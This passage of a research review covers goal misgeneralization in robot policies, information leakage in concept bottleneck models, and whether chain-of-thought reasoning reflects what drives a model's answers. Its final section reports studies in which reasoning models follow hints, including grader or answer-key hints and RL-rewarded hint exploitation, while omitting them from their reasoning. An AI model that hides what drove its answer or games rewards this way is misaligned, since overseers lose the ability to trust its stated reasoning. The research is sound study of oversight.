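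Zhang and colleagues also tested what the direct pathway carries. In a task about orange juice, they kept the image tokens from receiving the instruction and gave the movement tokens an instruction for a different object. The gripper went to that object's old place in all 50 trials, compared with 30 when the movement tokens received no instruction.

Under the strict count, pi-0 never reached for the moved object with either cut. Its attention to named objects was already weak after general training on robot data, before fine-tuning on LIBERO. So pi-0 and pi-0.5 usually make the same mistake, but only pi-0.5 has a working link to strengthen between the name and the object.

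These results come from one simulated arm and two models. The cuts also don't fully separate language from vision, because the instruction tokens take in some information from the image, so the direct pathway isn't purely verbal.

### "Red" as a signal to move down

A robot can also learn to associate a word with a movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with a coffee-making task in which the robot had to pick one of two objects, either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). In training, "red" was paired with a downward movement, but in the test the red object was at the top. The robot had encountered all the objects and positions before, so it had practised every movement it needed.

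| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| pi-0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

Guessing would score 50%. A robot that ignored colour words and always took the upper object would score 100% on "red" and 0% on "blue", which also averages 50%. GR00T-N1.6 scored 5% on both, so the words affected its choice, nearly always in the wrong direction. The paper concludes that "red" triggered the downward movement directly, regardless of where the red object was.

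Being-H0.5 mostly took the upper object regardless of the instruction, while Pi-0.5 often stalled. The paper hypothesizes that Pi-0.5 stalled because the instruction pulled it down, the image pulled it up, and the two signals cancelled out.

The GR00T-N1.6 result weakens one of the replies to the sceptic. Pretraining on language teaches a model that "red" is a colour, but the robot's data can still teach it a second, easier use of the word. "Red" then has the same problem as "dax", the nonsense word that always referred to a black pencil, even though the model began with a much better understanding of "red".

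### Strengthening the instruction as the robot acts

Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, exaggerates whatever difference the instruction makes. At each step it computes the movement with the instruction and the movement without it, then combines them:

movement = without + ω × (with − without)

With ω = 1, the result is the model's ordinary movement. Suppose the instruction is to move towards an object on the right, but the arm would move 1 cm to the left with the instruction and 4 cm to the left without it. Setting ω to 1.5, the value used for pi-0.5, multiplies this 3 cm difference by 1.5, so the arm moves −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5 cm to the right. Raising ω too far makes the movements less accurate.

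The movement without an instruction can come from the same model without the instruction or from a second model trained only on images. With the second model, pi-0.5 touched the named object in 46.3% of the counterfactual trials instead of 30.8%, and completed the request in 21.7% instead of 13.2%. With a real arm, success rose by 17.2% on average. The method can't supply a skill the robot lacks.

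However, strengthening the instruction can make matters worse if the model associates it with the wrong place. When Zhang and colleagues tried the single-model version on moved objects, pi-0.5 reached the alphabet soup in only 5 of 50 trials, down from 21. In most trials it went to the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

Their own method, pathway-separated guidance, treats the two effects of the instruction separately. It computes how the predicted direction v changes when each pathway is cut, giving a grounding effect v_g and a direct effect v_d, and then uses

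new v = v + 5v_g − v_d.

This amplifies the effect that comes through the image and removes the effect that bypasses the image. The table compares the two methods in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Their figures differ from Fang and colleagues' because they counted a reach only if the gripper first closed on the named object, and they left out one group of counterfactual tasks.

| Test | pi-0.5 | With counterfactual action guidance | With pathway-separated guidance |
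|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects: reached | 62.6% | 61.1% | 76.5% |
| Moved objects: task completed | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| Counterfactual instructions: reached | 17.7% | 24.7% | 30.9% |
| Counterfactual instructions: task completed | 12.3% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Original tasks: completed | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

Among trials with moved objects, the hardest group improved more than the average, with reaches rising from 22.0% to 52.6% and completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights 5 and 1 partly based on trials they later included in the evaluation. But reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% on the trials in that group that shared no task or starting position with the tuning trials.

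The method depends on the model already linking an object's name to the object. It did not increase reaches for the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little of the model's attention to the right object. When applied to pi-0, it produced 6 reaches in 500 trials and no completed tasks.

### Training on scenes that need the words

The alternative is to change the training data so that neither shortcut fits it. To avoid the scene shortcut, the robot needs examples of different instructions in the same scene. Glossop and colleagues produced these from existing recordings. A vision-language model might propose "turn right at the orange table" for a recording of a wheeled robot driving straight along a path. A simpler policy that had learned only basic commands, such as "turn right", then supplied the movement. People judged about 70% of the new instructions to be accurate.

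Even with this much error, the extra data improved success on 27 navigation tasks by 27%. When other objects were present, a robot arm trained the same way succeeded twice as often as one trained on the original data. When only one plausible object was in view, the two did about equally well, as expected if the method improves the use of instructions rather than skill.

To avoid the instruction shortcut, a robot needs training on the same instruction in different scenes. Chen and colleagues created these examples in simulation by mirroring scenes and their demonstrated movements, keeping only the pairs that worked when replayed. They trained on the original and mirrored versions together. With this training, pi-0.5's success rate rose from 36% to 59% in tests where objects swapped places, but only from 21% to 28% in tests where the request changed.

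Their experiment with a real robot arm shows the value of variety most clearly, because both policies learned from the same number of demonstrations, 400. One policy was trained on a single arrangement of objects and succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. The other was trained on four arrangements and succeeded in 35 of 40. The sceptic could fairly cite this result as support, since the instructions were the same and only the scenes differed.

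Changing a scene can also hurt performance. When Chen and colleagues mirrored one group of scenes from front to back, success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes required different movements but looked too much like the originals for the model to select the right movement.

Retraining also helped only with distinctions present in the new data. In one group of tasks, every instruction was about a bowl, and the added scenes varied where it should go. When the researchers asked for a new destination, the original model still put the bowl in the old place in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 3 of 30 for the retrained model. When they named a different object, both models still picked up the bowl.

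A few demonstrations of the neglected requests can help a lot. Fang and colleagues trained pi-0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each main task and up to two of each alternative, then tested four of the alternatives with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations of each alternative | Successes in 40 trials | Successes with counterfactual action guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

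Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead of the data. Their method, LangForce, adds a reward based on

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)],

where v now stands for the image. The ratio compares how probable the demonstrated movement a is with and without the instruction ℓ. If it is 0.6 either way, the logarithm is zero. If it is 0.6 with the instruction and 0.1 without, the logarithm is about 1.8. Training therefore favours a model whose instruction adds something that the image doesn't already supply. Success in the unfamiliar simulated scenes rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, and a real arm handling vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 trials instead of 71.

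By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v). If the image completely determines the instruction, the denominator is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the logarithm of the ratio can't be positive. The method can therefore make better use of a weak signal in the data, but there is no signal to use when the confounding is complete. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution.

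Supervision that identifies the right object during training can have a larger effect. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) studies world action models, a related family of robot policies. It describes two internal signals that compete to determine the action, one for the object that the scene favours and one for the object that the instruction names. The researchers added an extra output and trained it on counterfactual examples to identify the named object. This strengthened the second signal and raised instruction-following success from 5.1% to 65.1%. They removed the extra output before the robot acted, so the benefit came from what the policy had learned, as with Lampinen and colleagues' explanation head.

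### Telling a wrong goal from a missing skill

A robot that fails a counterfactual instruction may have pursued the wrong goal, failed to connect the word with the object, or been unable to carry out the movement. Success rates don't distinguish between these causes. The place where the gripper first closes is more informative, provided that the named object has moved from its old position and the scene's usual target is in neither place.

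| What the robot does | Further evidence | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the named object but drops it | None needed | Skill |
| Makes no coherent movement | None needed | Skill, or conflicting signals |
| Completes the scene's usual task | Can carry out the request once the usual target is gone | Wrong goal |
| Goes to the named object's old place | Cutting the direct pathway sends it to the object | Wrong goal |
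| Goes to the named object's old place | No cut sends it to the object | Grounding |

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could have carried out the intended goal. Pi-0.5 often meets this condition. With the direct pathway cut and its weights unchanged, it completed 81 of 200 tasks with moved objects, up from 15. Pi-0 mostly doesn't meet it, but the definition allows a little extra tuning, and nobody has reported whether tuning on a few demonstrations would be enough.

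By this standard, much of what Fang and colleagues observed is goal misgeneralization. In their counterfactual trials, pi-0.5 completed the old training task 60.9% of the time. This is an upper limit on how often it pursued this kind of wrong goal, because the robot might not have been able to pick up some of the requested objects anyway. Lack of skill accounts for a smaller part of the failures. Pi-0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials but completed the request in only 13.2%, so about 18% of trials failed after the robot reached the right object.

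A test also has to rule out lucky successes, since a request may match what the robot would have done anyway. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving models, runs each situation twice, once for each of two feasible requests that exclude each other, such as turning left and continuing straight. A car that ignores its passenger can satisfy at most one request in each pair, so it could score 50% on single requests but would never pass a whole pair.

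Testing a robot with pairs of instructions catches the scene shortcut but can miss the instruction shortcut. Pi-0 changes its destination when the instruction changes, so it could pass every such test as long as the objects stay where they were in training. Combining two instructions with two arrangements of the same objects would catch both shortcuts, because a robot has to use both the instruction and the scene to get all four combinations right.

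## Whether a named concept carries only what its name says

In the robot experiments, pi-0.5 often responded to the word "milk" by going to where the milk used to be. The named numbers in a concept bottleneck can go wrong in a similar way. Designers may call one of them "coin present", but a network computes its value from the image, and that value may depend on more than coins. Reading the names won't reveal this, although it was enough to find the opponent in the Pong agents' list.

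### A coin score that depends on the wall

In an invented example, a version of CoinRun shows the whole level at once, so every image contains a coin. The policy receives only one concept, a score between 0 and 1 for "coin present". The score is 0.9 when the agent is near the right-hand wall and 0.6 anywhere else. If a score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the concept is correct in every image.

During training the coin is always next to the wall, so the policy can earn the full reward with the rule "run right until 'coin present' is above 0.8". Someone who read this rule would probably conclude that the agent was looking for coins. But when the designers move the coin to the middle of the level, the "coin present" score there is only 0.6, so the agent runs past the coin to the wall.

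Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted concept, C is its true value and Y is the answer the model should give. The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the coin example, let Y be whether the reward is close, and suppose it is close in half of the images. The true concept is "yes" in every image, so it provides no information about Y. The score settles Y completely, which is worth one bit.

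A predicted concept can also contain too much information about a different concept:

I(Ĉ₁; C₂) > I(C₁; C₂)

Because of this leakage between concepts, the remedy that worked in Pong can fail. Suppose the list also included "near the wall" and a designer deleted it. The coin score would still carry that information, so the agent could keep using it.

Rounding the coin score to yes or no would remove its information about the wall. But the policy would then have no information to steer by, because "coin present" doesn't specify where the coin is. Leakage is most useful to a model when its concepts leave out information the task requires.

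### How training produces leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares Koh and colleagues' three ways of training the concept predictor g and final part f of a bottleneck.

| Training | What g learns to produce | What f receives in training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | True concept values |
| Sequential | True concept values | g's predictions |
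| Joint | True concept values, plus whatever helps f | g's predictions |

Joint training minimizes

λ × concept error + answer error,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The usual measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct value. In the coin example, a predictor that always gave a score close to 1 would have almost no concept error, while the scores of 0.9 and 0.6 have an average error of 0.31. But with a constant score, f can only guess whether the reward is close, which costs ln 2, or 0.69. With the leaky scores, f can be nearly certain. Joint training therefore favours the leaky scores if λ is below about 2.2.

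Raising λ makes the penalty for this leak outweigh its benefit. But g could instead output scores of 0.99 and 0.98, which carry the same information, and the benefit would outweigh the penalty up to a λ of about 46. This may be why Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. When λ was above about 10, their models often learned the task badly.

In sequential training, g finishes learning before f starts, so g isn't trained to help f. But g's scores also reflect its confidence. If it was trained mostly on coins next to walls, it may give higher scores to coins there, and f can learn to use the difference. In independent training, f is trained only on zeros and ones, so it can't learn to use the difference between 0.6 and 0.9.

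Graded scores leak more than yes-or-no values because a yes-or-no value carries at most one bit, while a score can carry as many as its precision allows. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when scores could be any number than when they had to lie between 0 and 1, and raising λ reduced leakage less for the unbounded scores. A final part that is too simple for the task also causes leakage, because g then has to do some of its computation. Models whose final part could only compute a weighted sum of concepts leaked more in seven of nine comparisons when the true rule was more complicated than that.

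Researchers disagree about whether yes-or-no concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues treat leakage as impossible when training is independent and the predicted values are yes or no. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work to say that such concepts do leak, though less. Both statements can be true if the earlier work trained f on g's predictions. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million possible combinations, so an f trained on predictions can use patterns in g's mistakes that never appear when f is trained only on true values.

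Yes-or-no concept values reduce accuracy only slightly compared with graded scores when the list of concepts is good. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compared the two on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 200 species and 112 labelled features, such as wing colour. Accuracy was 67.3% with yes-or-no values and 67.5% with graded scores. On two collections of everyday images, yes-or-no values lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Park's own model, which updates related concepts when one is corrected, reached 72.4% on CUB with yes-or-no values, and Park reports that the model doesn't leak.

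### Correct concepts that a model doesn't rely on

Concept accuracy can't reveal leakage, because a score of 0.6 and a score of 0.9 both count as a correct "yes". Parisini and colleagues showed this with pairs of about equally accurate models. They replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared the resulting accuracy with that of an f trained on true values from the start.

| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
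|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | Scores between 0 and 1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Synthetic table | Unlimited scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Images of 3D shapes | λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Images of 3D shapes | λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

The last model already predicted almost every concept correctly, so the replacement rarely changed a "yes" to a "no". It mainly removed the fractions, and the model's accuracy collapsed as a result.

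A large shortfall is good evidence of leakage, but a small one doesn't rule it out. Parisini and colleagues therefore also estimate the leakage directly. For each concept they calculate

[I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. They set negative values to zero and average over the concepts. Across eight datasets, this score's correlation with the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. A similar score for leakage between concepts had correlations of 0.41 to 0.86.

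This score compares amounts of information, so it can miss a concept that has lost some of the right information and gained the same amount of the wrong kind. Makonnen and colleagues use a measure that avoids this problem:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

To estimate leakage, they train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and the predicted concepts. If the second classifier does better, the predicted concepts must contain information that the true ones don't. On synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell with the actual amount. Some estimates were below zero, which is impossible for real leakage, so small values are hard to interpret.

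Another test is to retrain the model with meaningless or irrelevant concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, using a popular kind of bottleneck that gets its concept scores from a vision-language model. They replaced sensible concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" or with terms from Roman law. The models still identified more than 85% of images correctly on a task with 100 kinds of object.

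The explanation is simple algebra. In these models, g multiplies the image's numerical encoding x by a matrix A, and f multiplies the result by a matrix B. Since

B(Ax) = (BA)x,

the two steps are equivalent to a single matrix applied to the image. With enough concepts, that matrix can be nearly anything, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to g, which prevents the two matrices from merging. Accuracy with meaningless concepts then fell by about 25 points. That still leaves it at around 60%, where guessing would score 1%, so the non-linear step reduced the problem without solving it.

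Designers with hand-labelled concepts could run a similar test by shuffling the concept labels among the training images before retraining. A model that uses only the concepts should then do no better than chance, and any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the concepts.

### A name that covers the surroundings

All of these tests can miss the case most like goal misgeneralization. A predictor trained on CoinRun's original levels could learn to recognize the end wall and label it "coin". It would be right in every training image, so Ĉ would equal C and both measures of leakage would be zero. Independent training and yes-or-no values wouldn't help either, because the predictor would still output "yes" in response to the wall rather than the coin.

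The mistake would become obvious in a level with the coin somewhere else, where the predictor would wrongly detect a coin at a bare wall. Finding it requires images that show the coin and the wall separately, but these don't have to come from the agent's training. Labelled pictures of coins in other places would be enough to test or retrain the predictor, without new levels or rewards.

The available evidence that concept predictors respond to features outside the named concept comes from image classifiers. Espinosa Zarlenga describes a 2021 analysis in which Margeloiu and colleagues used importance maps and found that even accurate predictors did not rely only on the concept's own features. Later work found that predicted concepts can also depend on the wrong part of an image. Importance maps are weak evidence about how a network uses a region, as the Pong maps showed, but they are better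 suited to detecting whether a "wing" score responds to something outside the wing.

Some designers try to prevent this by cutting out the part of each training image that contains the concept and adding the cut-outs to the training data. The predictor then gets examples of the object without its usual background. But the method requires a way to locate the object, which may be another network that makes the same error.

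### A concept that nobody listed

When the list of concepts lacks information the task requires, a bottleneck can either omit that information or encode it in the concepts it has. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and trained models with three values of λ on each. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) studied a missing concept using pictures of imaginary robots. A model had to classify each robot as a "Glorp" or a "Drent" by its body parts, including whether its feet were pointy or flat. The feet came in ten styles, five pointy and five flat, but the training pictures contained only six. The researchers assumed that people labelling those pictures would list the six styles as separate concepts and never write down "pointy" or "flat".

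In the test, 40% of the robots had feet in one of the four new styles, so the correct answer for all six foot concepts was "no". Even after the researchers corrected every concept on the list, an ordinary bottleneck classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. When the list included "pointy or flat", the figures were 91% for these robots and 93% for the others.

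The list of six styles would have looked complete to anyone who checked it against the training pictures. Designers choosing an agent's concepts are in the same position, since they have no reason beforehand to include a concept that matters only in new situations.

### Labels from another model

Designers increasingly get concept labels from large pretrained models, as Ye and colleagues did for games. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with the datasets' own. The quality of the labels depended heavily on the images. For birds, 97% of the features Grounding DINO reported were present, and it reported 90% of the features present. On the same measures, the best labeller for celebrity faces, LLaVA, scored 69% and 67%. The best for simple computer-generated shapes, CLIP, scored only 32% and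 30%, perhaps because such images were unlike its training data. These models were fairly small, and newer ones may do better.

Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on the labels. To measure leakage, they tried to predict the answer from the least relevant concepts first, and checked whether the predicted values worked better than the true ones. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

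| Task | Source of concept labels | Answer score | Match with true concepts | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a red pill shape? | Dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Is the celebrity male or female? | Dataset | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Which species is the bird? | Dataset | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

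In each task, CLIP or LLaVA produced a model that answered nearly as well as one with proper labels but had much worse concepts. In the model labelled by LLaVA, the concepts most mixed up with others included "goatee" and "wearing lipstick". Both are strongly associated with the answer, so the model may have attached these names to a general impression of gender. Debole and colleagues didn't test which features the labels tracked, so this is only a plausible reading.

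The bird model trained on CLIP's labels has almost no leakage by this measure, yet its concepts hardly match their names. The true concepts identify each species completely, so the predicted concepts can't contain more information about the species than the true ones do. A leakage score near zero therefore doesn't mean that a concept matches its name, and designers need to check its accuracy too.

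Skirzyński and colleagues found that correcting automatically labelled concepts can make a model less accurate. When CLIP labelled the robots' body parts, an ordinary bottleneck classified 71.9% of robots correctly. Setting every concept to its true value reduced this to 53.6%, not much better than guessing between two types. Rounding the model's own scores to yes or no, without correcting them, reduced accuracy by a similar amount, so the model's accuracy had depended on the fractional scores. Park found a similar decline with everyday images. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 of 143 concepts were corrected, although the correct values in that test also came from CLIP.

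Having a language model make the corrections is also risky, because it can be accurate on average and still often be wrong about a concept that matters. In the robot task, a language model and a simulated expert both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections recovered 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, while the language model's recovered only 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether the robot had knees, which was the concept that most often needed correcting.

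### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can foresee and label everything a task will require. A model that uses only the listed concepts therefore can't be accurate, and people rarely want to give up much accuracy for an explanation.

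Limiting leakage can greatly reduce accuracy. In one experiment, bird classifiers learned from only 22 of the 112 concepts. A bottleneck with independent training, and therefore very little leakage, identified 47.6% of birds correctly. Another model reached 73.3% using 500 extra numbers that had no names or labels. The two models predicted the named concepts almost equally well.

The extra numbers let information bypass the concepts, because the final part computes f(ĉ, ψ(x)) instead of f(ĉ), and ψ(x) can contain anything from the image. Some models allow the same bypass by representing each concept as a list of numbers rather than a single score. Parisini and colleagues note that one such design's accuracy on bird images stayed essentially the same when up to 90% of the concepts were missing, which suggests that the named concepts contributed little.

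A model with a bypass often stops responding to corrections. To fix this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the answer when every concept is set to its true value. This encourages the final part of the model to use the named concepts whenever they help and to take only the remaining information from the bypass. With this term, even the model with 500 extra numbers improved when people corrected its concepts.

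It also relied on mostly the same concepts as the model without leakage. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two models without leakage that differed only in their random seed. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0. These results are good evidence against the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct or understand.

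Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the extra part supplies the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays where a correction can change it. A bird model could meet both conditions and still carry a misleading feature, because its 500 numbers could record whether there was water in the background. If the background improves predictions in a way that nothing else in the image does, the first condition requires the model to keep that information.

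Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but considers them a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to address them. That is reasonable when the concepts are meant to explain a classifier, but when they are meant to keep an agent from pursuing a proxy, a shortcut around them removes the guarantee that made a bottleneck attractive.

The robot experiment suggests that leaked information may also fail in new situations. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that could pass on information about the feet without a concept for it. None did better than an ordinary network, even with perfect corrections. In one design, a simple classifier trained on the new foot styles could recover "pointy or flat" from the model's internal numbers with 99% accuracy, but a classifier trained on the old styles was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The information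 was present, but in a form that a model trained on the old styles couldn't reliably use.

### What would have to hold for agents

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which give one answer per picture. Skirzyński and colleagues relate it more closely to agents by pointing to software that asks a language model fixed questions about an agent's proposed action. A rule then uses the answers to decide whether the agent may take that action. In such a system, the questions are the concepts and the rule is the final part.

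A policy can pursue a proxy through leakage only if a network computes the concept values and the policy learns from these predictions rather than the true values. Leakage couldn't affect the positions that the Pong agents received, because they came from the game's memory. Learning from predicted values is likely in reinforcement learning, because an agent usually has to act on its predictions while it learns. If reward also trains the concept predictor, this resembles joint training, and leakage is even more likely.

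Leakage can cause goal misgeneralization only if the leaked information also concerns the proxy and helps the agent earn reward in training. A "coin present" score that rose as the agent approached the coin, wherever it was, would leak the coin's location, but this would help the agent pursue the intended goal.

Agents may be more vulnerable than classifiers in one way, because they act over many steps. A policy with memory could add up differences in a score that are too small to matter in a single image. Rounding the score to yes or no also restricts such a policy less than a classifier, because the policy receives new values at every step.

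The measures need adapting too, because an agent's task has no single correct answer Y for each image. Designers who suspect a particular proxy, such as being near the wall, could use it in place of Y. They would measure how much the predicted concepts improve a classifier's guess about whether the agent is near the wall, compared with the true concepts alone. They could also change the concept scores directly. In the invented CoinRun level, setting "coin present" to 0.9 halfway along should make the agent stop there, and holding it at 0.6 should make the agent keep running even when it reaches the wall. Moving the wall while leaving the coin in place would show whether the "coin present" score itself depends on the wall.

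## Whether a written goal or reason is what drives the action

A sentence that states a goal or a reason may leave out the factor that decided the action. This is the opposite of the problem with concept scores, which can carry more information than their names imply. Language agents store their goals and plans as sentences, and many language models now write a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) before they answer or act. People read both to find out what a model is pursuing.

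A written goal or reason can be readable, complete or causal, and it can be any one of these without the others. It is readable if a person can understand it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts reasoning as complete if it discloses all the critical causes of the conclusion, even if it skips many internal computations. The text is causal if changing it would change the action to match.

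Suppose an assistant writes "I chose the 9 a.m. flight because it is the cheapest" and books that flight. Anyone can read this reason, but it is incomplete if the assistant also favoured the flight because it came first in the list. If someone edits the assistant's reasoning to say that the 11 a.m. flight is cheaper, and the assistant still books the 9 a.m. flight, the stated reason wasn't driving the choice.

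The argument for language agents holds only if the written goal causes the agent's actions. The written plans must also be fairly complete, because people are supposed to catch dangerous plans by reading them.

### A bias that the reasoning left out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions in prompts that favoured one answer. In some prompts, the user said which answer they thought was right. In others, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). The models often switched to the favoured answer and wrote a plausible argument for it, without mentioning the user's opinion or the pattern in the examples.

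Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether the same thing could make a language agent's plans drift away from its goal. They were not very worried, because the model inside an agent would not receive biased prompts, and because GPT-4 produced neither the wrong answers nor the faulty reasoning when they tried similar prompts on it. They also expected that the pros and cons GPT-4 gave for a plan, if asked, would reliably match the changes it would make to the plan in other circumstances.

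The first reason doesn't account for how much an agent reads. Its prompts contain web pages, people's messages and its own earlier conclusions, and any of these can favour an answer without anyone intending it. The second reason was a quick check of one model, and researchers have since tested many others.

### What reasoning models leave out

Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned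 it, so the models weren't just being brief. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The table covers the five kinds that consisted of added text. Those hints changed 10,276 answers.

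| What the hint said | Answers changed | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

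The first row is the most worrying for language agents, which constantly reread their own earlier conclusions. If a wrong conclusion gets into an agent's memory, the agent may stick to it and give other reasons for doing so.

Across all five kinds of hint, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, with no strong relation to model size. These rates depend a lot on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was more generous, though the model may also have changed. Judging the same answers a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. In all the tests, models often omitted something that changed their answer, but the measured frequency differed between tests.

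Young also cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The proxy behind a misgeneralized goal works like a helpful hint throughout training. In CoinRun, for example, the wall always led the agent to the coin during training. If a language model relied on such a proxy, it might be least likely to mention the proxy in its reasoning while the proxy still produced the right results.

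It also matters which text people read. A keyword search in Young's study found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. In 0.5% of its cases, the hint was mentioned only in the final answer.

### Changing the reasoning to see what happens

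Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that omitting a hint shows only that the reasoning is incomplete. A model's computation involves a huge number of simultaneous operations, so any written account must leave some out, but it may still accurately describe part of the process.

Reading a transcript can't show whether the written reasoning produced the answer, because a model can get its answer directly from the prompt and then write a justification that looks exactly like reasoning that led to it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that finding out requires altering the reasoning and observing the effect. Zaman and Srivastava did this for cases in which a hint had changed the answer but the reasoning hadn't mentioned the hint. They mostly used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then repeated the tests on two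 larger ones.

The simplest test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using what it had written. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for the larger models. But with one exception, when the hint was a tag containing the answer, the larger models almost always gave the same answer without their reasoning.

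In another test, researchers adjust the model's weights to make it "unlearn" a single reasoning step, instead of deleting the step from the written reasoning. They then ask for the answer with no written reasoning. For one small model, at least half of the chains of thought they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. But the method works only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so in those cases the model didn't need the text. The test therefore shows that the text matched something the model relied on, but not that writing it produced the answer.

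A third method, causal mediation analysis, measures how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, c the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and c′ the reasoning it wrote with the hint. Then

direct effect = p(question + hint, c) − p(question, c)

indirect effect = p(question, c′) − p(question, c)

Suppose p starts at 0.10. It rises to 0.40 if the researchers add the hint but keep the old reasoning, and to 0.35 if they use the new reasoning without the hint. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.25. The experiments that cut the two pathways in the robot model pi-0.5 followed similar logic.

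When the hint was a professor's opinion, its indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The hint changed the arguments the models wrote, and those arguments affected their answers. Someone who read the arguments would find a real cause of the answer but would not learn that the hint had influenced the arguments.

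Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that models would mention more hints if they had more chances. In close to 90% of cases, one small model acknowledged the professor at least once in 16 attempts. This offers limited reassurance, because a model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would reach about 89%. A person overseeing an agent normally has one chain of thought to read.

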